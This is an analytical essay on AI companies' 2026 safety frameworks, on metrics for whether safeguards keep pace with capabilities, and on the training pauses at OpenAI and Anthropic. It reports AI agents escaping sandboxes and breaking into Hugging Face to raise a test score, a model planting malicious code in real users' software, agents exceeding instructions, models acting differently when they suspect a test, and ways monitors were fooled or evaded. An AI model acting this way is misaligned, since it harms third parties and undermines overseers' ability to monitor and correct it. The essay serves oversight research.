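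People also disagree about how governments would react if Anthropic paused. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Karnofsky thought that in the conditions of early 2026 a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help competitors raise money and recruit. He adds that a company has more credibility in proposing that everyone slow down if it is in the lead. He also does not think that every company would stop if it trusted the others to, because some that are not far behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

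These are judgements about politics at a particular time. Karnofsky says a unilateral pause could become a good idea later, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models nine months after the rewrite.

### Critics of the rewrite

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's policy used to start from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't match them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Existing protections remain in place, so the change applies to future models. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that the company would pause.

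In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy sets no conditions a model must meet before release. He also worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to stop, and the policy's text supports this concern. In May 2025, the company promised to develop procedures for pausing training and to run exercises to make sure they would work. The 2026 versions contain no such promise, although Anthropic would need the same preparations to keep its remaining commitments to delay.

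Another complaint is about trust. In a companion essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz examines how far the company broke its promises. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had escape clauses from the start, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Other companies may follow Anthropic in dropping commitments without adopting its reports and goals. Karnofsky considers this a limited loss because he doesn't believe any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy. Williams and Freund partly agree. They would rather Anthropic change its policy honestly than keep a promise it wouldn't fulfil or invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. They came to view the rewrite more positively as they studied it.

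They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. This criticism is strong because neither measure would put the company far behind its rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't justify omitting them. They also argue that if regulation is the only solution to that problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

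Their remaining objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. Karnofsky says that the company wanted experience with reviewers before committing further, and that the threshold should ideally be lower. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July, it narrowed internal access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees.

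### Readiness outside the companies

Governments, hospitals and power companies also need to be ready, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't make that a condition for going ahead. At its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to attacks. Its Roadmap also proposes laws that become stricter as risks increase. Both could help governments prepare.

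Public readiness matters most directly for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy had kept cyber operations under assessment without setting a formal threshold, and version 3.0 removed them. OpenAI's framework covers them, but it requires safeguards only for OpenAI itself.

A developer's own safeguards may protect the public only for a while. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations. Its developer blocks such requests, but a less careful rival will release an equally capable model in six months, and the power companies need 18 months to install repairs. The public is then exposed for a year, however good the first developer's safeguards are. To account for this, a developer would have to estimate how fast power companies can make repairs and how soon rivals will catch up, and it can't learn either of these by testing its own models.

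## Attempts to measure safety readiness, 2026

To apply a relative-speed threshold, a developer has to know how good its safeguards are and how fast they are improving. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to measure both, and developers published some results. This work covers only the readiness of developers, not that of power companies or regulators.

### Comparing safety research with capability research

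Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, and three of them bear most directly on whether AI speeds up capability research more than safety research.

The simplest method is to test models on both safety research and capabilities research tasks. Developers already publish many such scores, and outsiders can repeat the tests on released models. But most existing tests are about software engineering, and few cover work typical of safety research, such as examining a model's internal workings. Scores also stop rising once models can answer nearly every question. A developer can make its results look better by omitting weak ones, and a model scores too high if test questions have leaked into its training data.

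Controlled experiments that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together give stronger evidence. They are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and participants' skill may vary from year to year. The results also depend on the tasks, because well-defined tasks favour AI working alone and vague ones favour collaboration.

A company can also ask its staff how much AI speeds up their work, then compare the safety team's answers with those of the team that trains new models. This takes little effort, but people misjudge their own productivity and may leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each project writing code and half planning. AI now writes all the code in almost no time and makes planning 10% faster. If the researcher considers only the work that remains, they will report a gain of 10%, although they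 now finish 2.2 times as many projects. If capability research involves more coding than safety research, a survey would understate the speed-up in capability research more.

Even accurate answers would give only the two speed-ups, not the starting rates. For capabilities, Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much less computing power models need each year to reach the same score, but they propose no such measure for safety. They also warn that good news about safety research could encourage developers to take more risks.

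### Measuring oversight

Most of the other metrics relevant to readiness concern the oversight gap, which is the oversight AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. The table shows who could check each metric and how a company could improve its result without improving its oversight.

| Measure | What it records | Who could check it | How to make it look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sabotage | Share of staged sabotage that a company's monitors catch | Outside testers with internal access | Stage only obvious sabotage |
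| Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, cheat or sabotage in tests | Outside testers with access to the model | Train the model on similar tests |
| Reviews of past work | Defects in AI-produced code and analysis, and how closely people had checked it | Auditors with company records | Look less hard for defects |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Governments, through confidential reports | Define incidents narrowly |
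| Staff numbers and time | How many researchers remain and how long they spend checking AI's work | Auditors, or anyone with public job data for the numbers | Count a quick glance as checking |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions on training runs, computing power and releases | Governments, through confidential reports | Understate AI's part |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Auditors | Approve every request automatically |

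Chan and colleagues think companies could most easily start with high-stakes decisions, staff time and permission lists, and that reviews of past work would take the most effort. But those reviews come closest to measuring the gap itself. If people check AI-written code as carefully as before and still let more defects through, the work needs more oversight than it gets.

But a company can only count the defects it finds. Suppose 10% of AI-produced work has defects and staff eventually find four fifths of them, so the company reports 8%. A year later 12% has defects, but staff are busier and find only half, so the reported figure falls to 6% even though the work has got worse. Counts of subversion incidents have the same flaw, because a company with poor monitoring detects few of them.

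Planted sabotage avoids this problem because the testers know how many attempts they made. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find such monitors very hard to beat. That conclusion depends on models planning in writing that monitors can read.

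Most of these measures also describe automation that has already happened, and they may barely move when the pace changes most. By Amdahl's law, AI that does 95% of research work almost instantly can speed up the whole at most 20-fold. At 99%, the limit is 100-fold. Going from 95% to 99% would be a small change on a chart of how staff spend their time, but it could make research five times as fast.

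Chan and colleagues note that companies, which would collect most of the data themselves, might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent groups run some of the surveys and that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide which company had the gap.

### Testing what researchers understand

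None of these measures comes with a level at which a company should slow down. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) ask, "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" They cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. The figure alone does not show whether 26% is too much, and the person who approves the work may not understand it.

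Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly through a comprehension audit. Independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study the records. They then question the people responsible at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes, as in a doctoral examination. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them.

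The researchers need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves, and how they carried out the work and why. They also need to know the main findings and the analysis well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. For each important point, at least one person must be able to answer questions about it and must have understood it when the team approved the work.

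If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the company suspends the whole unit's right to release anything.

This is a relative test for one part of readiness, comparing what a team needs to understand with what it does understand. A team can pass even if it works five times as fast as before, or fail even if it works slowly.

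The number of audits needed is fairly small. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same confidence takes 90 audits. The number of audits needed hardly depends on how much research the company does, so it stays manageable as research speeds up. But the audits then catch a smaller share of the failures. With 200 projects per quarter, 50 of which would fail, 17 random audits find about four failures. With 2,000 projects, 500 of which would fail, they still find about four. Random audits can therefore show that understanding is declining, but they can't stop most of the work that nobody understands.

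Researchers could cram before the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for money or access could judge it too leniently. Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice and unplanned follow-up questions to discourage cramming, and outside auditors, ideally not chosen by the company, to reduce leniency. They would also forbid punishing individuals for a failure, which gives staff less reason to bluff.

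Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. The proposed pilot would run at least 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits missed what they didn't understand.

The evidence that understanding is falling is also indirect. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations. By mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for code without. Comments fell nearly as much for code without those signs, so reviewers may have less time to review any code, or AI may have written much of that code too.

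Audits set a clear threshold for stopping one project, but each company would still have to decide in its safety framework how many failed audits mean that the company as a whole is moving too fast. A team could also get full marks and still produce a misaligned model, because the audit doesn't require anyone to know why the model behaves as it does.

### What developers already publish

Anthropic's public safety goals are specific enough that one can tell whether the company has met them. In February 2026, it set a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds at least as many serious ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties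 it ran from April to September.

The work took 229 days instead of 316, about 1.4 times as fast as planned. This figure isn't directly comparable with METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, because that estimate is relative to past progress rather than a plan. An early finish may also only mean that the goal was easy. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. The wider aim was to stay ahead of state-backed attackers, who may be much better than bounty hunters. Finding security holes more effectively also doesn't measure how many remain.

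Security levels are easier to compare between companies when an outside body defines them, as RAND does. A company can change what its own levels mean without renaming them. In May 2025, Anthropic revised a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

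Anthropic's Risk Reports combine test results and other evidence into a rating for each danger. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for the best tests. Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after disclosing a fault in its filters that it had missed for eleven months. Any score for those safeguards during that time would have been too high, and that error alone might have kept a relative-speed threshold from being triggered.

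Outside review of these ratings has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. This kind of review can find faults in an argument but can't discover a broken filter that the company doesn't know about.

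### When better models make measurement worse

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can inflate test scores because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

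Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects half of all tests, testers see misbehaviour in 5.5% of them. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects 96% of tests, they see it in about 1.4%. The measured rate falls by about three quarters because the successor is more capable of recognising tests, even though it is no better aligned.

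AISI's figure doesn't measure the size of this error for Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and behave the same anyway. Anthropic measured the effect on behavior more directly by examining the model's internal activity during alignment tests. It found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse.

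During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that, in simulated repeats, the model often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects it is being tested, so tests give stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

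Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The better scores reflect better safeguards only if training is the reason, so a threshold based on speed relative to safety readiness would need someone to determine which explanation is correct.

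A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch some of what tests miss, but models now need to write down less of it. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI tested could only solve problems that would take such a student six minutes.

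AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested, which lacked its usual safeguards, refused to take part in 64% of runs. If it made an attempt in all the others, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The 16% figure reflects the model's restraint as well as the monitor's performance, so a company could cite whichever figure suited it. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

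In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. S has so far stood for something a developer builds up over time. These results suggest that part of S falls as C rises, even if the developer removes nothing, because a monitor that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's.

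One answer is to read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic's interpretability team has largely moved from trying to explain fully how models work inside to research that can help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's figure of 43% comes from the same kind of tool, so the estimate of how far the tests mislead is also uncertain.

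Permission lists, security tests and comprehension audits don't have this weakness, because a model can't improve the result by detecting that it is being tested. They measure less of what matters about alignment, but their errors don't grow just because models become more capable.

### Capability and safety have no common unit

AISI reports some results in minutes and others in percentages. Nobody knows how many more percentage points of detection would offset another ten minutes of unwritten reasoning. A relative-speed threshold requires this conversion rate, written as R(C) in the formulas.

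Safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because it depends on events that should almost never happen. A few hundred questions can show that a model answers about 70% correctly. But to be 95% confident that a model causes a disaster in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, testers need about 300,000 realistic trials with no disasters. Even that many isn't enough if the model can recognise that the trials are tests.

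The protection a model needs also depends on how people use it and who attacks it. A model that can start training runs without approval needs more oversight than the same model answering questions, and a filter becomes less adequate when attackers find a new way around it. The protection required for a given level of capability can therefore change while the model and its safeguards stay the same.

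A **checklist** avoids the conversion by naming the safeguards that each capability requires, as the early safety frameworks did. Outsiders can check it fairly easily if the items are specific. But it treats a safeguard that barely passes the same as one that passes comfortably, and it can't include protection against dangers nobody has thought of. A company can also redefine an item, as Anthropic did with insiders. Safety cases are more flexible, but someone has to judge the argument.

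A **lag in months** counts the time between a model's arrival and the arrival of the safeguards it needs. This is easy to understand, but it can mislead when progress accelerates. Suppose the lag shrinks from nine months to six while AI progress doubles in speed. The developer seems to be catching up, but six months now contain as much progress as twelve did before, so its safeguards are further behind its models. The lag should therefore be measured in months of progress at a fixed baseline speed. It can also be known for certain only in hindsight, since nobody knows when an unfinished safeguard will be ready.

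A ratio of resources, such as the share of staff or computing power that goes to safety, would be the easiest measure for auditors to verify. Chan and colleagues propose counting staff by team, but their categories for computing power don't separate safety from other research. A company could raise its ratio by relabelling projects, and much work serves both safety and other purposes. The bigger problem is that the ratio measures effort rather than protection, so a company that steadily uses a fifth of its computing power for safety may be keeping up or falling far behind.

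An **expert estimate of risk** is the only one of these that combines capability and safeguards in a single quantity, the chance of a catastrophe. In its August report, Anthropic bases its estimate for misaligned models on eight main claims, many of them expressed in words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers can interpret these words very differently. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures and each is "unlikely", the total risk is 0.1% if "unlikely" means 10%, but 2.7% if it means 30%. One of the arguments rests on the company's alignment tests, and Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among that argument's limitations.

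Estimates like this would be more useful as numbers, with ranges, from several people who don't work for the developer. They could then provide the trigger that the other measures lack, such as a rule to slow down whenever the estimated risk rises from one report to the next. Anthropic's misalignment rating would have triggered that rule in August 2026. So would its revised rating for chemical and biological weapons, although that rating rose because of an old fault in a filter, not the speed of progress. Such a rule would also give a company a reason not to look for old faults, so someone else would have to look for them. The reports would have to come more often as AI progress accelerated.

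## Developers slow down because safeguards lag, July to November 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work because their safeguards weren't good enough for their models. They had no agreed measure of safety readiness, so they acted on security incidents, test results and their own judgement, and each decided for itself when it could go on.

### The breach and the employees' letter

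On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents were pursuing the score and did not have a longer-term scheme.

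The breach raised the question of whether OpenAI had already crossed one of its own lines. Under its framework, a model is at the critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models seemed to have reached this level. OpenAI didn't answer questions about it. One of the experts, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also pointed out that parts of the definition were vague enough to dispute.

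A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, nearly a quarter of them anonymous, and the blogger Willison later reported 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

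In an open letter, frontier lab employees warned that automated research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, so that the world would have "the option to buy time", but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

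The letter sets the danger line relative to safety readiness. OpenAI endorsed it, but the statement Mowshowitz quotes mentions only speed, saying that acceleration "may be so high that the world will need to pace" AI. When OpenAI explained its own slowdown three weeks later, it talked about safeguards.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had critical cyber capabilities. Its framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

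OpenAI described a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat whatever earns a high score on practice tasks, so the model can also learn to cheat. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. Many Astra jobs also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, a small example of differential progress. In a separate post, OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

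Before the breach, OpenAI had monitored the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. The monitoring system checks for problems such as unauthorised access and data theft. If it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't.

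OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. If a company used a fixed amount of computing power entirely for monitored work, it would get about 17% less work done (1 − 1/1.2). After 12 weeks, it would have lost as much work as in a two-week halt. The real loss is smaller because some computing power goes to work that needs no monitoring. But permanent monitoring can slow a company more in the long run than a widely reported pause.

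OpenAI ended its statement by saying that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities, which in the earlier symbols means keeping S above R(C). 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Altman similarly promised to act if the company judged that capabilities were advancing faster than safety and alignment. OpenAI had said nearly the same thing in earlier documents, but this time it had stopped some training because of it.

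On 25 September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. It had just disclosed that agents searching US government websites during the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again.

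OpenAI resumed frontier training on 23 October, four weeks later, with tighter security and no internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new environments.

The incidents behind the second pause may have happened before the August safeguards were in place, so they don't show that those safeguards failed. But OpenAI was still reviewing the incidents more than a month after it had restarted training, so it had judged itself ready before it had fully worked out what its agents had done.

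### Anthropic's own backlog

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models broke into real systems during tests. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some was still waiting for human review.

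The same post describes an earlier pause that comes closer to a relative-speed rule than anything OpenAI did. Reinforcement learning takes place in "environments", which are scored practice tasks. If a model can cheat in an environment, training may teach it to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production models' environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and asked the people who had written the environments to find and fix the faults. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and put them back only once they were fixed.

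Suppose staff write 500 environments a week and reviewers can check 400, so the backlog grows by 100 a week. A four-week freeze on new environments lets reviewers clear 1,600, the amount that builds up in 16 weeks. When the freeze ends, the backlog starts growing again at the same rate unless the company has used the time to speed up checking or makes fewer environments.

Anthropic can compare the number of environments written with the number checked, whereas capability and alignment have no common unit. Other parts of AI development may allow similar comparisons, such as lines of code written and lines reviewed. But these counts don't measure how well the checking was done, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

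Anthropic also concluded in April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

Even so, the company had misjudged its readiness. In a September assessment of four break-ins by its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records, had found only three of the break-ins. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, but after further study it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased towards believing that nothing was real. One set of its newer monitors would have missed the worst case because they accepted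 the model's reasoning.

A relative-speed threshold based on Anthropic's June estimates would therefore have used too high a value for S. Anthropic learned of the error from incidents that it looked for only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

In the same assessment, Anthropic calls it critical that alignment and security "mature faster than capabilities advance". This standard is about rates of improvement, while OpenAI's "stay ahead" is about current levels.

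### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a general slowdown, in which companies would improve capabilities more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Under his proposal, companies could continue training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and would let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so.

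Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He says it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the Hugging Face breach, in which many agents worked together and attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but he thinks a similar group of more capable agents could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

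The breach showed him how badly agents could behave, and the acceleration suggested that much more capable agents would arrive before anyone fixed the problem.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, had already published an open letter calling for a pause. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time because nobody could say "what would you do with the extra time". The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

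This argument is good for alignment research but weaker for the other parts of safety readiness. Secure buildings, vetted staff and new laws take a long time, and people could have started on them in 2023 without a better model to study. In 2026 Anthropic still could not secure itself against the most capable states, and three more years of work on that would have helped.

The argument also lacks a rule for when to stop waiting for more informative models. Researchers will probably learn more about dangerous AI from next year's models than from this year's, so a company could again use the same reasoning to put off slowing down. Amodei avoids this by estimating how soon the danger will arrive, but his answer then depends heavily on that estimate.

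Others thought the companies' pauses were too small to matter much. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that staying in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). He wants governments to stop the development of superhuman, autonomous AI altogether. President Trump, by contrast, told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

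### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

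The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect, but still considers the delay less significant than the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic announced at the same time.

Delaying the training run by six weeks can set the company back by only a few days because its other research continues. During the delay, people and AI systems can keep finding better algorithms and improving existing models. The run can then use what they find, so it should produce a better model than it would have six weeks earlier.

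Two or three days is less than 1% of the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September. He expected that year to come from coordination between companies, not from a single delay by one of them, but the estimate still suggests that holding back individual training runs is a poor way to gain that much time.

If research continues and the later run makes up most of the lost time, Anthropic should also lose much less than six weeks of its technical lead. Its commercial loss could be larger, because customers may have to wait longer for the new model. Amodei's phrase "very substantial" fits the commercial loss better than the effect on the pace of AI.

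A delay can give safeguards time to catch up even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose the systems that will hold the new weights need five more weeks of security work than Anthropic had planned for. If pretraining began on the original date, the first weights would spend five weeks in systems that thieves could break into more easily. A six-week delay would eliminate that exposure. The benefit for alignment is harder to judge, because the later run will probably produce a more capable model, which may need more alignment work.

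### What set off each step

| Step | Reasons given | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, announced in August | The breach, Astra's possible cyber abilities and rapid internal progress | Tougher environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI keeps its largest planned run on hold, August | The same | More evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, August | Break-ins by its own models | A new monitor or a manual review |
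| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, 25 September to 23 October | Agents exceeding their instructions on government websites | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks, announced in November | A need for better security and alignment | Enough progress on both |

Most of these steps followed an incident. An incident is convincing evidence that safeguards are inadequate, but it comes after they have already fallen short. The exceptions are Anthropic's freeze in April and its delay in November, when the company acted on shortfalls it foresaw.

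Thresholds for AI research played little visible part. OpenAI mentioned rapid progress in its internal research only as a reason the work on safeguards was more urgent, and it didn't cite either of its thresholds for AI self-improvement. It slowed down because of its capability threshold for cybersecurity. In June, it had also tightened its controls as its models approached the top threshold for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

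Anthropic noted signs of acceleration in its August risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company wasn't slowing development broadly, although its staff were heavily using an unreleased model that was noticeably better than its predecessor at many internal tasks.

The reason for the November delay is less clear. Twenty days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Its policy calls for work on security and alignment once that threshold is met, and Anthropic gave those same two purposes for the delay. The threshold may well have influenced the decision, but Amodei didn't give it as the reason, and the policy wouldn't have required a delay if a competitor was close behind.

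Neither company's speed test would have triggered the summer pauses. Most of the METR researchers involved leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't doubled its pace by mid-July, and OpenAI didn't say it had reached its own, higher multiple. But by July, both companies' safeguards were plainly inadequate for the models they were testing.

### Who decides that safeguards are ready

The pauses show that concern about readiness can constrain a company. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. It was also under commercial pressure at the time. 刘 notes that investors were disappointed with its revenue, which grew 18% in the second quarter while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

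But the companies also had something to gain from looking careful. According to Nolan, both were reportedly preparing to go public, and they seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously. Some commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that a company could use a safety pause to excuse a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a real pause from an excuse. The commenters also asked what evidence outsiders would see that OpenAI had met its standards.

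Under OpenAI's framework, a group of the company's leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. These people all work for the company or sit on its board, and they decide how much protection is enough, whether the company has it and when training resumes. A company that wants to restart can therefore satisfy the rule by lowering R(C) or raising its estimate of S.

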